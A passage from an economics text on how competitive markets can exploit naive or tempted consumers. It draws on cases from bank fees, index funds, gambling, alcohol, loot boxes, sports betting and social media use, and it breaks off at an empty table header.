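Repeat purchase also lets sellers learn about their customers. In Johnen's *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (2015), firms find out from past purchases which customers are naive, and rivals don't have this information.

Suppose a bank account costs 100 a year to run. Half the customers are naive and pay 50 a year in hidden fees, while the other half are sophisticated and avoid them. After serving these customers for a year, a bank knows which ones are naive. It can charge sophisticated customers 100 and break even, and charge naive customers an advertised price of 75. The naive customers think they have a bargain, but with the fees they pay 125, and the bank earns 25 on each.

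In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel market, a rival would undercut this price. But here, a rival that advertises an account at 74 attracts both kinds of customer, because naive customers also expect to avoid the fees. It earns 24 on each naive customer and loses 26 on each sophisticated one. The old bank's profit is therefore safe, even though the banks offer identical accounts and compete on price.

The bank earns most when only some of its customers are naive. If half are naive, it earns an average of 12.50 per customer. If 80 percent were naive, a rival could afford to advertise an account at 60, and the bank would have to match it and earn only 8 per customer. This example leaves out the full model's random variation in firms' offers.

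Johnen finds that banks may not give these profits back by competing harder for new customers. A bank without customers has nothing to lose by exposing hidden fees, so each bank prefers its rivals to have enough customers that they choose not to expose the fees. Johnen also reports that the main results hold when some naive customers learn, as credit card customers partly do.

Johnen proposes sharing customer data with every firm as a remedy. Rivals could then make offers only to naive customers, and competition would lower those customers' total cost from 125 to 100. Sharing the data would also reduce privacy and show every firm which customers are easiest to exploit. Johnen himself cites work by Heidhues and Kőszegi in which people are worse off when all firms can identify naive customers.

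The evidence that firms profit this way is indirect. Johnen points to a finding that risk and other observable characteristics explain only about half of the variation in what people pay to borrow on credit cards. Private information about naivety could explain part of the rest, but so could differences in how hard people search for a good deal.

### Satisfied customers

Reputation gives sellers a reason to maintain whatever customers reward, whether or not it is good for the customers. Klein and Leffler use the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that reputation can protect. A restaurant that served worse burgers would lose its regular customers, and one that used less salt and sugar might lose them too. Luca's estimates imply that an independent restaurant's revenue would fall by about 2.5 to 4.5 percent if the change lowered its rating by half a star.

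Buyers can judge the pleasure of a burger once they eat it, which makes it an experience quality, but the burger's effect on health over many years is closer to a credence quality, which is hard to judge even after consumption. The nurses in Akerlof and Shiller's example gained less than a pound a year from everything they ate, so none of them could have traced the gain to a particular brand of crisps and given it a bad review. Reviews written soon after a purchase miss such harm, and users' ratings of chatbot answers have the same problem.

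Repeat purchase can be more misleading than reviews. Reviews at least record whether people liked a product, while a repeat purchase shows only that someone wanted it again, and Robinson and Berridge's work suggests that people can want something without liking it. Mollie, the slot machine player in Las Vegas, would look like a loyal customer in a casino's records. Most regular customers of a burger restaurant probably enjoy the food and would defend their choice, but sales data can't distinguish them from customers who wish they could stop.

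## The slow rise of index funds

It is easier to tell whether an investment fund leaves its customers better off than whether a burger restaurant does, because people who put savings into a fund mostly want more money at the end. For decades, many American savers held expensive funds when cheaper and usually better ones were available. The cheap funds eventually won more than half the market, which makes them the best counterexample to the claim that competition inevitably exploits buyers' weaknesses.

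A mutual fund pools money from many people and invests it in shares or bonds. In an active fund, managers pick investments they expect to do well. An index fund copies a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Both kinds charge a yearly fee, called the expense ratio, and take it directly out of the fund's assets. Investors never get a bill for this fee, unlike credit card late fees, which customers see on a monthly statement.

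### Why active investors trail the market

The economist William Sharpe used arithmetic to show that active investors as a group must do worse than index investors. Suppose that a market rises by 10 percent in a year, and that index investors own 40 percent of every company. They earn 10 percent before costs. Active investors own everything else, so together they must also earn 10 percent before costs. If research and trading cost them 1 percent, they are left with 9 percent. A skilled manager can still beat the market, but only if other active investors do worse than the market.

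Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that index funds have to trade too, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their members. Active managers can profit from those trades and may be worth some fee even as a group. Professional managers could also beat the market at the expense of amateurs who pick their own shares.

In practice, few of them do. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses its indexes to funds and so has a financial interest in the result, has compared active funds with its indexes since 2002. *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026) reports that the 25 years to 2025 included only three in which most active funds investing in large American companies beat the S&P 500. In 2025, 79 percent fell short. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 67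 percent.

Active funds do worse over longer periods, because fees accumulate and lucky streaks end. Ro (2026), in *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster*, reports that 89 percent trailed the index over five years and 93 percent over twenty. Active managers look better in some other markets, such as emerging markets, where only 38 percent of funds trailed their index in the first half of 2026. However, half a year is too short to separate skill from luck.

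A 1 percent fee is larger than it sounds because it comes out every year. Suppose someone invests $10,000 for 30 years in a fund that earns 7 percent a year before fees.

| Yearly fee | Growth after the fee | Value after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6.95% | $75,100 |
| 1% | 6% | $57,400 |

The expensive fund leaves the investor with $17,700 less, or nearly a quarter of the final sum. In the first year the difference is only about $95, and a good or bad week in the stock market easily hides it.

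### Bogle's folly

John Bogle, the founder of the fund company Vanguard, launched the first index mutual fund on 31 August 1976. He hoped to raise $150 million but got $11.3 million. Morningstar's *The index fund turns 50* recounts that the fund could afford only 280 of the 500 shares in its index, and that others in the industry called it "Bogle's folly" and indexing "un-American". According to Zweig's *Birth of the Index Mutual Fund*, the banks that organised the launch wanted to refund investors, but Bogle refused. The fund also charged a sales commission of up to 6 percent at first, so it was not especially cheap to buy.

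Vanguard's investors own its funds, and the funds own the company. An ordinary fund company has shareholders who profit when customers pay higher fees, but at Vanguard a higher fee would only move money from customers' savings to a company they own.

Index funds grew slowly for decades and then quickly. They held 19 percent of American fund assets in 2010, 34 years after Bogle's launch, according to *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026), a report for the industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute. The report shows their share rising to 28 percent in 2015, 40 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025, when they held $19.3 trillion. These figures include exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange throughout the day.

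Fees also fell. The table shows the average yearly fee on mutual funds that invest in shares, weighted by the money in each fund.

| Type of fund | 1996 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1.08% | 0.64% |
| Index | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| All | 1.04% | 0.40% |

These averages imply that index funds held about 5 percent of the money in such mutual funds in 1996 and about 41 percent in 2025. If their share had stayed at 5 percent, the overall average fee would still have fallen to about 0.61 percent. So roughly a third of the decline came from the move to index funds and two thirds from lower average fees within each type of fund.

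Vanguard (2026) estimates that indexing has saved investors $570 billion in fees since 2000. The company assumes that index investors would otherwise have paid the average fee that active funds charged at the time, an assumption nobody can check.

### Eighty-five versions of the same fund

Some investors may knowingly pay high fees for an active fund because it offers a chance of beating the market. An expensive S&P 500 fund offers no such chance, because it holds the same shares as a cheap one. *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2003) uses these funds as a nearly pure test of whether competition makes prices converge.

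They counted 85 S&P 500 funds open to ordinary investors in 2000, treating versions of one fund with different charges as separate funds. Including sales commissions spread over several years, the cheapest cost 0.095 percent a year and the most expensive 2.68 percent, or $9.50 and $268 a year on a $10,000 investment. The most expensive fund still held 1.1 percent of all the money in these funds, compared with 1.4 percent for the cheapest.

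New competitors raised the average fee that investors paid. The number of funds more than tripled between 1995 and 2000, and the average fee rose by a fifth, from 0.268 to 0.322 percent. Of the funds that entered from 1995 to 1999, 25 charged more than 1 percent and only seven charged less than 0.40 percent. Funds already in the market mostly cut their fees in those years. This is close to what Akerlof and Shiller would expect from free entry, because the unusual profits attracted more firms that charged high fees.

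Hortaçsu and Syverson explain the spread partly by the trouble of looking. In their model, an investor who has found one fund keeps searching as long as another look costs less than it is likely to save. If funds differ only in their fees, the expected saving is

ρ₁ × s₁ + ρ₂ × s₂ + …

where each s is the saving from switching to a particular cheaper fund and each ρ is the chance of finding that fund on the next look.

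Suppose there are three funds, charging 0.1, 0.5 and 1 percent a year, and an investor with $10,000 is equally likely to find any of them with each search. An investor who has found the 1 percent fund could save $90 or $50 a year by switching, so another search is worth (90 + 50)/3, or about $47. For one who has found the 0.5 percent fund, the possible saving is $40, so another search is worth about $13. An investor who values the effort of searching again at $30 will reject the most expensive fund but accept the middle one. An investor who values it at $60 will take the first fund they find, and a few such investors are enough to keep the most expensive fund in business. For someone with $1 million, each search is worth a hundred times as much, which may be why fees varied much less among funds for large institutions.

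Fairly small search costs were enough to reproduce the actual range of fees. Hortaçsu and Syverson suspect that many who paid more were novices, because millions of Americans bought their first mutual fund in the 1990s. But some investors may have wanted something besides the shares, such as advice or an account with a company they already used.

### Seeing the fees isn't enough

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) tested both explanations with an experiment in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* They asked well-educated participants to divide $10,000 among four S&P 500 funds and rewarded them according to how their choices later performed. The best choice was to put everything in the fund with the lowest fees, because participants got no advice or other service from the funds that could justify paying more.

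Participants overwhelmingly failed to minimise fees. Some received a clear summary of the fees, so they didn't have to look for them. This group chose somewhat cheaper funds, but most still didn't put everything in the cheapest.

Many people relied on each fund's average yearly return since it opened. This figure is useless for choosing between funds that track the same index, because it mostly reflects when each fund started. A fund that opened just before a good decade for shares looks better than one that opened just after it. Relying on past returns led people to pay more for the same shares, though past performance is a sensible guide to many other choices, such as which plumber or restaurant to use.

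People with more financial knowledge paid lower fees. Those who chose expensive funds were less confident in their decisions, and Choi and colleagues report that these buyers sensed they were making a mistake. This is unusually good evidence of a mistake by the buyers' own standard, and it is also evidence against the idea that disclosure alone protects them.

### Commissions for advisers

Hortaçsu and Syverson cite a survey in which 60 percent of investors had consulted a financial adviser before buying a fund. Traditionally the adviser's pay came from the fund, either as a commission at purchase, called a load, or as a yearly charge included in the fund's fee.

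A fund with a 5 percent load takes $500 from a $10,000 investment, most of which can go to the adviser. An index fund that charges 0.05 percent collects $5 a year, which leaves almost nothing to pay an adviser. Advisers who depended on commissions therefore had a reason not to recommend the cheapest funds. Their position resembles that of the credit-rating agencies in Akerlof and Shiller's account, because both earned more when the investors who relied on their opinions paid too much.

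That system has mostly disappeared. Li reports that funds with no load and no yearly charge for distribution received 46 percent of mutual fund sales in 2000 and 92 percent in 2025. More advisers now charge clients directly, usually a percentage of the client's savings. This reverses their earlier incentive to recommend expensive funds, because a cheaper fund leaves room for a higher adviser's fee. If a client is willing to pay 1.5 percent a year in total, an adviser can charge 0.5 percent when recommending a fund that charges 1 percent, and 1.45 percent when recommending one that charges 0.05 percent.

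The adviser in this example keeps the whole saving. The fall in fund fees therefore overstates how much investors have gained, because some of them now pay for advice separately. In *2026 US Fund Fee Study*, written for the research company Morningstar, Evens and McCann (2026) acknowledge this but think investors probably still pay less for advice than they used to.

### What drove the change

Li considers the shift to funds without commissions the main reason for the long decline in average fees. Evens and McCann also credit competition and investors' growing awareness of costs. Awareness probably grew, but Sharpe's arithmetic and Vanguard's fund were available for many years before index funds reached even a fifth of the market.

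In *Why Do Index Funds Have Market Power?*, Brown, Egan and colleagues (2023) estimate how much different obstacles to lower fees still mattered between 2000 and 2020. About 95 percent of ordinary investors did not reconsider their index funds in any given month, so fewer than half reconsidered them even once a year. New low-cost funds often took about five years to reach scale. The same inertia keeps people paying for subscriptions, but here it mattered less than the difficulty of finding and comparing funds. In the model, removing inertia would lower the average fee by 22 percent, since investors who reconsider more often gain little if they then choose badly. Making funds easy to find and compare would lower the average fee by 52 percent, and doing both would lower it by 81 percent.

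Employers helped by narrowing the choice. Many Americans save for retirement through a 401(k), a plan in which the employer chooses the available funds, usually 10 to 30, and participants receive fee information in a standard form. Brown and colleagues find that savers in these plans respond to fees about twice as strongly as other investors do. Near the end of the period, the gap in fees between expensive and cheap index funds (the 90th and 10th percentiles, weighted by assets) was 0.08 percentage points in the plans and 0.40 in the wider market. Part of that difference may reflect employers leaving out the worst funds.

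The courts gave employers a reason to be careful about the funds in their retirement plans. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), workers complained that their plan offered the ordinary versions of some funds when cheaper institutional versions were available. The US Supreme Court ruled that people who run such plans have a continuing duty to monitor the investments they offer. The fee data can't show how much of the decline came from such lawsuits, and index funds had begun to rise well before this ruling.

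Technology also helped lower fees. Brown and colleagues estimate that the arrival of ETFs cut the fees on ordinary investors' index funds by 39 percent. About three fifths of that cut came from added competition, and the rest from the lower cost of running an ETF. So competition did protect investors here, though they would have benefited much more if they had found it easier to compare funds and had switched more readily.

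The effect of Vanguard's ownership is harder to assess, because it is a single case. In the price-floor model of Heidhues and colleagues, no firm tells naive buyers about a better product that earns it nothing. A company owned by its customers can have a reason to do so anyway. But companies without that ownership structure later copied the product. Fidelity introduced index funds with no fee in 2018, and by 2025 investors at Charles Schwab paid the same average fee as those at Vanguard, 0.07 percent.

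Most plausibly, Vanguard kept a cheap alternative on the market until employers and advisers had reasons to choose it, and competition then spread it quickly. Individual learning helped, but the experiment suggests it would have been slow on its own. The case refutes the claim that exploitation always wins in a competitive market. It gives much less support to the view that competition fixes such problems promptly, since an investor who bought an expensive fund in 1976 could have retired before the cheap ones took over.

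### Funds that follow fashion

Cheap index funds earn their sellers little profit, so sellers have an incentive to offer more lucrative products. One is the specialised ETF, which invests in a fashionable theme such as cannabis or electric cars. Many are technically index funds, because someone creates an index of cannabis or electric-car companies for them to copy.

In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023), Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni, Byungwook Kim and Rabih Moussawi found that specialised ETFs lost about 30 percent, adjusted for risk, over their first five years. High fees explain only a small part of this loss. Companies tend to launch these funds when a theme is attracting attention and its shares are already overpriced, so investors buy shortly before returns disappoint. Because the appeal of novelty harms investors more than the fees do, a rule requiring clearer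 fees would do little to reduce their losses.

Evens and McCann count 1,538 fund launches in 2025. One in five were leveraged share funds, nearly all of them ETFs. Such a fund typically aims to double or triple the daily movement of an index or a single company's shares. The new leveraged funds charged an average fee of 1.17 percent.

A leveraged fund can lose money even when the underlying shares end up where they started. If a share rises from 100 to 110 one day and falls back to 100 the next, it gains 10 percent and then loses 9.1 percent. A fund that doubles each day's movement gains 20 percent and then loses 18.2 percent, so it goes from 100 to 120 and then to about 98. Over many volatile days these losses add up. Evens and McCann note that the funds are generally not meant for long-term investors. A trader who holds one for an afternoon may know exactly what it does. The launch figures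 don't show how many buyers misunderstand the funds or buy them for the excitement of gambling.

Evens and McCann write that as profits shrink, "the proliferation of higher cost offerings is only natural". They also mention funds tied to digital assets and funds that use derivatives to produce income, where competition has not yet lowered fees much. The average fee on newly launched funds was higher in 2025 than in any of the previous ten years.

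But launches are a poor guide to where most savings go. In the same year, investors added a net $694 billion to the cheapest fifth of funds and withdrew a net $244 billion from the rest.

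## Gambling, alcohol and games that depend on heavy users

An investor can switch to a cheaper index fund and lose nothing, but gamblers and drinkers may know what they are paying and still feel an urge to continue. Companies that sell gambling, alcohol or random prizes in video games earn most of their money from a small share of their customers. If those customers wish they could stop, most of the revenue comes from exploitation, but they may instead be enthusiasts who can afford what they spend.

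### How much the heaviest users pay

According to the University of Liverpool, David Forrest and Ian McHale analysed 139,152 British online gambling accounts from seven operators, covering July 2018 to June 2019. The 10 percent of accounts that staked the most supplied 79 percent of revenue. For slots, casino games, poker and bingo, the top 20 percent supplied just over 90 percent.

Auer and Griffiths, in *Differences in online gambling expenditure*, studied 926,086 people who gambled on 15 websites in six countries in October 2025. The top fifth of players placed 95 percent of the money bet in the United States and 79 percent in the Netherlands, the lowest share of the six countries. These are shares of money bet, not money lost, and a gambler who wins now and then can bet the same €10 many times before losing it.

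Alcohol sales are less concentrated. In *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?*, Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) combined two national surveys from 2013 and 2014. A quarter of the population drank more than the government's guideline of 14 units a week, or roughly six pints of beer, and supplied 68 percent of revenue. The heaviest drinkers, 4 percent of the population, supplied 23 percent (women drinking more than 35 units a week and men more than 50).

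The most extreme figure comes from *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024), which used complete records for 2.5 million players of a free mobile puzzle game. Almost all of the company's in-game revenue came from loot boxes, which are lotteries for virtual items, and 1.5 percent of players supplied 90 percent of it.

### Why a few customers can dominate harmless markets

Many ordinary businesses also depend on a minority of their customers. Under the 80/20 rule of thumb, or Pareto effect, the top fifth of customers bring in about 80 percent of revenue. Deng, Lesch and Clark (2021) give convenience stores and book sales as examples in *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling*. Drinking in England is not unusually concentrated by this standard, since the heaviest fifth of drinkers consume 70 percent of the alcohol. The textbook chapter *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction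 Markets* explains that a lopsided pattern appears whenever people differ enough in how often they like to buy something.

The figure also depends on how long researchers track gamblers. Deng and colleagues studied 30,902 people who used the online casino run by the government of British Columbia. The top fifth accounted for 81 percent of losses in the first month but 90 percent over the year, partly because heavy gamblers kept playing while occasional ones started and stopped.

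Suppose a casino has 20 regulars who each lose 40 a month and 80 occasional players who each lose 2.50. The top fifth of players account for 80 percent of the month's losses. If the regulars stay and new occasional players replace the old ones every month, the casino has 980 customers over the year. The top fifth is now 196 people, including all the regulars, and they account for 84 percent of the year's losses, even though nobody's habits have changed. When Deng and colleagues followed only the people who had gambled in the first month, the top fifth's share stayed at about 81 percent all year.

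Comparisons between products can also mislead because the studies count different people. The gambling studies include only people who gambled, the alcohol study includes people who never drink, and the game study includes people who play for free. A free game with a million players who pay nothing will look extremely dependent on its heavy spenders, even if those spenders are content.

### Matching spending to harm

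Researchers can learn more by checking whether heavy spenders show signs of trouble. Self-exclusion, in which gamblers bar themselves from gambling for months or years, is a useful sign because it is voluntary. In British Columbia, 16 percent of the fifth of gamblers who lost the most had excluded themselves at some point, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

This suggests that not all of the heaviest losers are contented high rollers. Still, 84 percent of the heaviest losers had never excluded themselves, though many people with gambling problems don't use the scheme. The same figures imply that 59 percent of those who had excluded themselves were outside the top fifth. Some of them may have cut back afterwards, but losing a lot of money is an imperfect guide to who has a gambling problem.

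In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) surveyed regular British sports bettors, who also reported their spending on other kinds of gambling. They used a nine-question index that scores people from 0 to 27, where 3 to 7 indicates moderate risk and 8 or more indicates problem gambling. The table covers August to October 2020.

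| Activity | Share of players scoring 3 or more | Their share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 14% | 15% |
| Online sports betting | 15% | 40% |
| Online slots | 36% | 53% |
| Online casino | 37% | 90% |
| All gambling | 14% | 44% |

Lotteries hardly depend on people at risk and online casinos depend on them heavily, but the exact shares are much less certain. In the survey's earlier wave, before the pandemic, people scoring 3 or more made up 13 percent of the sample and accounted for 29 percent of all spending, but only 12 percent of spending on online sports betting. A few people can swing these results. One person in that wave reported spending at least £100,000 at online casinos, more than two fifths of the total for everyone surveyed. The amounts are also self-reported and roughly measure money staked, not money lost.

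In Britain, the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25 percent of losses on slots, casino games and similar products, compared with 15 percent for the least deprived fifth. In the United States, *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* (McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur, 2024) tracked the finances of 1.2 million people in 23 states. Its 2026 revision finds that people with higher incomes spent more on gambling after online betting began, but a smaller share of their income, so lower-income bettors were more likely to cross thresholds such as 1 percent of income.

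For example, someone who earns $200,000 a year and loses $4,000 has spent 2 percent of their income, while someone who earns $30,000 and loses $1,500 has spent 5 percent. The second person is probably in more danger, even though the bookmaker earns more from the first. In a University of California article by Clark (2024) about an earlier version of the study, Wilbur calls these groups "whales" and "minnows". His finding weakens the simple argument that revenue comes from the people who suffer most, because a company can earn most of its money from rich customers while doing most of its damage to poor ones.

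The 14-unit alcohol guideline is a medical judgement about low risk, and someone who drinks 20 may think the extra wine is worth it, so the 68 percent figure is weak evidence of exploitation. The 23 percent from the heaviest drinkers is more worrying, but the surveys didn't measure whether those drinkers wanted to drink less.

### Paying for the thrill

Amano and Simonov tried to find out what heavy spenders in the puzzle game were buying. Loot boxes contain characters that help players pass difficult stages. Because the contents are random, similar players end up with different characters, so the researchers could compare what they did next. Ordinary players played more after receiving a strong character, but heavy spenders who already had a decent collection hardly changed their behaviour.

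From such patterns, Amano and Simonov estimate that almost 90 percent of the value ordinary players get from loot boxes comes from help in the game, while for heavy spenders 97 percent comes directly from opening the box. This undermines the industry's argument that people spend heavily because they love the game, but it doesn't show that heavy spenders are worse off, because the model treats the thrill as a benefit. Ibnat (2024), commenting on the paper for the FTC in *In-Game Lotteries Discussion*, asks whether some of that apparent benefit reflects self-control problems, which can't be determined from purchase records alone.

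PsyPost's *Free to play video games carry heavy financial costs* describes a survey of teenagers in which heavy spending on games was unrelated to family finances. Among those who also gambled for money, heavy spenders on games were much more likely to meet the criteria for a gambling disorder.

Some of the spending also comes from mistakes about the odds. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025), 802 people traded lotteries online. A typical lottery paid nothing 70 percent of the time, 10 coins 29 percent of the time and 120 coins 1 percent of the time, for an average of about 4 coins. Some sellers could show buyers the five best results from 400 draws, which would usually include several jackpots. Others could hide the odds of the jackpot by combining them with those of the smaller prize.

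More than 80 percent of sellers chose a misleading presentation when they could, and buyers were willing to pay up to six times what the lottery was worth. Buyers knew how the sellers had picked the five results but still overestimated their chances. The experiment didn't vary the number of competing sellers, so it shows that sellers are tempted to mislead even without competition, but not whether competition makes the temptation stronger.

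Competition seems to have encouraged loot boxes in one respect. Amano and Simonov report that it kept the list prices of major games flat for 15 years while development costs soared, so companies looked for other ways to earn money, much as printer makers sell cheap printers and expensive ink. But the need to keep ordinary players also restrains the puzzle game's maker, because making the game harder would bring in more from heavy spenders but drive many of the others away.

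### Bettors who expect to break even

Researchers can compare mistakes and urges directly in sports betting. For *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) recruited frequent American bettors who let them see their betting accounts. The study had 444 participants, according to Stanford IFDM's *The rise of sports betting* (2026). On average, the bettors predicted that they would break even, but they lost 7.5 cents of every dollar they bet.

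To measure self-control, the researchers offered a bonus for betting less in future. People who expect to bet exactly as much as they want should value the bonus only for the money. Those who expect to give in to temptation should value it more, because it also helps them resist. Participants valued it 12 percent more than they would have without self-control problems. They also predicted their future betting fairly accurately, so they understood their urges, even though they were naive about their chances of winning.

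When Brown and colleagues converted both problems into cents per dollar, overoptimism was much larger. So even in a market notorious for customers' urges, these customers' main problem was misjudging the price. This may not be true of other gamblers. Sports fans can persuade themselves that they know the game, whereas Mollie, the slot machine player in Las Vegas, expected to lose. The participants were also better educated than typical weekly bettors and seemed less biased than them.

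Bookmakers earn especially high margins on parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. If a bookmaker keeps a share h of the money on each separate bet, and the outcomes are independent, then on a parlay of n bets it keeps

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A bookmaker that keeps an average of 5 percent of each single bet keeps 18.5 percent of a four-bet parlay, which pays only if all four bets win. People who bet on parlays were much more overoptimistic than other bettors. Parlays supplied most of the betting revenue in the three states that reported parlay revenue separately in 2024.

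Bookmakers compete with free bets and bonuses rather than better odds, because people who expect to break even have little reason to look for a bookmaker with a smaller margin. Hotels with hidden charges compete on room prices in much the same way. But informed customers do worse with bookmakers than with these hotels because, according to Wilbur, gambling platforms often ban or restrict people who win too often.

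Two remedies that the gambling industry favours did little in the experiment. Showing bettors their past results didn't make them less optimistic, because on average they already knew how they had done and expected to do better. Some bettors accepted an offer to set binding limits on their own betting, but many who recognised that they had a problem declined, preferring to keep their options open. This counts against Boudreaux's idea that people will pay for help resisting temptation, since many turned it down even when it was free.

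### What it costs to cut back alone

Companies would lose a lot of revenue if their heaviest customers cut back. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that alcohol sales in England would fall by 38 percent, or £13 billion a year, if everyone kept to the drinking guideline. The average price of a pint in a pub would have to rise by £2.64, to £6.15, to make up the loss on beer. In the textbook chapter's simulation, a limit on gambling losses that affected only 5 percent of bettors would reduce the operator's revenue by about 30 percent.

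Such estimates don't separate the effect of competition from that of the profit motive. Suppose a bookmaker has 100 customers. Five lose 1,000 a year each and the other 95 lose 50 each, for a total of 9,750. The bookmaker considers capping each customer's losses at 400 a year.

| Policy | Revenue from heavy bettors | Revenue from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5,000 | 4,750 | 9,750 |
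| One limit covering all bookmakers | 2,000 | 4,750 | 6,750 |
| Limit at this bookmaker only, and heavy bettors leave | 0 | 4,750 | 4,750 |

Acting alone costs the bookmaker 5,000, and its heavy bettors lose as much as before, but to other bookmakers. Competition accounts for 2,000 of that cost. Akerlof and Shiller are therefore right that rivals make restraint more expensive, but the other 3,000 would deter a monopolist too.

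### State monopolies and open markets

If competition caused gambling companies to depend on heavy users, a monopoly should depend on them less. In British Columbia, which has only one regulated gambling website, the top fifth of the site's casino customers accounted for 90 percent of losses. In Britain's open market, the top fifth accounted for just over 90 percent of losses on similar games. Researchers ranked customers by losses in one case and by stakes in the other, and Canadians can also reach unregulated sites. But the similarity suggests that dependence on heavy users has more to do with the product than with the number of sellers.

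A monopoly may still find it easier to impose limits. Auer and Griffiths report that Finland's state operator capped losses on online slots at €2,000 a month in 2022, and that Norway's state operator caps most customers' losses at about $2,000 a month, with lower limits for people under 25. Both caps allow far more than the average of about C$10,000 that the heaviest fifth of losing customers in British Columbia lost in a year.

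Governments can also set limits in markets with many companies. Germany normally limits each person's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed sites, and a central database checks each deposit. This solves the problem in the bookmaker example, because a gambler who reaches the limit can't deposit more with another licensed company. The table shows how much people bet in October 2025.

| Country | Share of money bet by the top fifth | Median bet in the month | Average bet in the month | Standard monthly deposit limit |
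|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95% | €395 | €11,165 | None |
| Canada (Ontario) | 94% | €272 | €6,434 | None |
| Spain | 91% | €150 | €2,868 | €3,000, which players can ask to raise |
| Britain | 88% | €215 | €2,123 | None |
| Germany | 86% | €74 | €638 | €1,000 across all sites |
| Netherlands | 79% | €317 | €1,327 | €700 at each site |

The typical Dutch player bet more than the typical British one, but the Dutch average was lower because fewer people bet very large sums, as a limit on large deposits should ensure. Auer and Griffiths conclude that stricter rules go with lower spending. Their evidence is only suggestive, since the sites weren't a random sample and the countries differ in many other ways. For example, most German sites offer only slots. Strict limits may also push heavy gamblers to unlicensed sites, which the study didn't cover.

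### Online betting in the United States

American sports betting was mostly illegal until the Supreme Court overturned a federal ban in 2018. States then legalised it at different times, so researchers can compare states that had legalised it with states that hadn't yet. *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that legalisation raised spending at online sportsbooks about tenfold. Only about 3 percent of people took up betting as a result, but the share of the whole population seriously behind on debts rose by about 0.3 percentage points. If new bettors accounted for all of that increase, the share of them seriously behind on debts roughly doubled.

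Betting by phone seems to do much more damage than betting in person. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* finds that credit scores fell by 0.7 points on average where any sports betting became legal, but by about 12 points where online betting was allowed as well as betting shops. The size of the online effect is uncertain, since an April 2025 draft used a somewhat different comparison and estimated 2.75 points. The textbook chapter cites another study in which calls to a gambling helpline rose by about 23 percent after states legalised online betting but hardly changed after they legalised betting shops. Advertisements for betting apps carry the helpline number, which may explain some of the calls.

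These studies are good evidence that easier access to gambling harms some people. They are much weaker evidence about competition, because legalisation changed access, advertising and the number of legal sellers together. Legal betting shops also gave people new places to bet but had little measurable effect, so the convenience of betting by phone explains the harm better than legal competition alone. A better test of competition would compare states that allowed a single betting app with states that allowed many.

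Newer entrants fit Akerlof and Shiller's account better. AIBM's *Sensible sports betting* (2026) warns that Americans can now bet on sports through prediction markets and finance apps, which offer fewer consumer protections and contribute nothing to state tax revenue. Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a game. Federal regulators oversee these markets instead of the states. If a state makes its sportsbooks limit their heaviest customers, those customers may therefore move to an app that doesn't limit them.

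## Social media and the criteria for exploitation

Social media platforms usually charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers, so a platform earns more when people stay longer. A platform exploits its users if an urge keeps them there longer than is good for them. As with heavy gambling, whether this happens depends on what "good for them" means, and economists disagree about that. Social media is a good market for comparing economists' standards because two experiments measured both what people do on the apps and what they would choose if they could plan ahead or act together.

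### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tracked the phones of about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. Because browsers were included, the results cover more than social media.

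The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than other participants, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes a day less. This lasting reduction suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

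Separately, the researchers let a random 60 percent of participants set daily time limits for their apps. Most people who reached a limit had to wait before they could override it, or couldn't override it at all. Setting limits was optional, but 89 percent set at least one strict enough to matter. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

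Allcott and colleagues use the payments to measure temptation in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so it would take about $2.68 an hour to cut a full hour. The limits cut use by 24 minutes in the first three weeks, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. So in the moment, people act as if an hour on the apps is worth $1.09 more than they thought when planning ahead.

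Habit adds to this effect, because giving in today makes the apps more attractive tomorrow. According to the researchers' model, people without self-control problems would eventually use the apps 48 minutes (31 percent) less per day. This figure is less certain than the 22 minutes the researchers measured directly. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as habits fade, but it shrank slightly during the experiment.

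People also vary widely around the average. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### What students would pay to shut down TikTok

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave on their own, then how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they chose whether all participating students, including themselves, should leave, and put a price on that choice.

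| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
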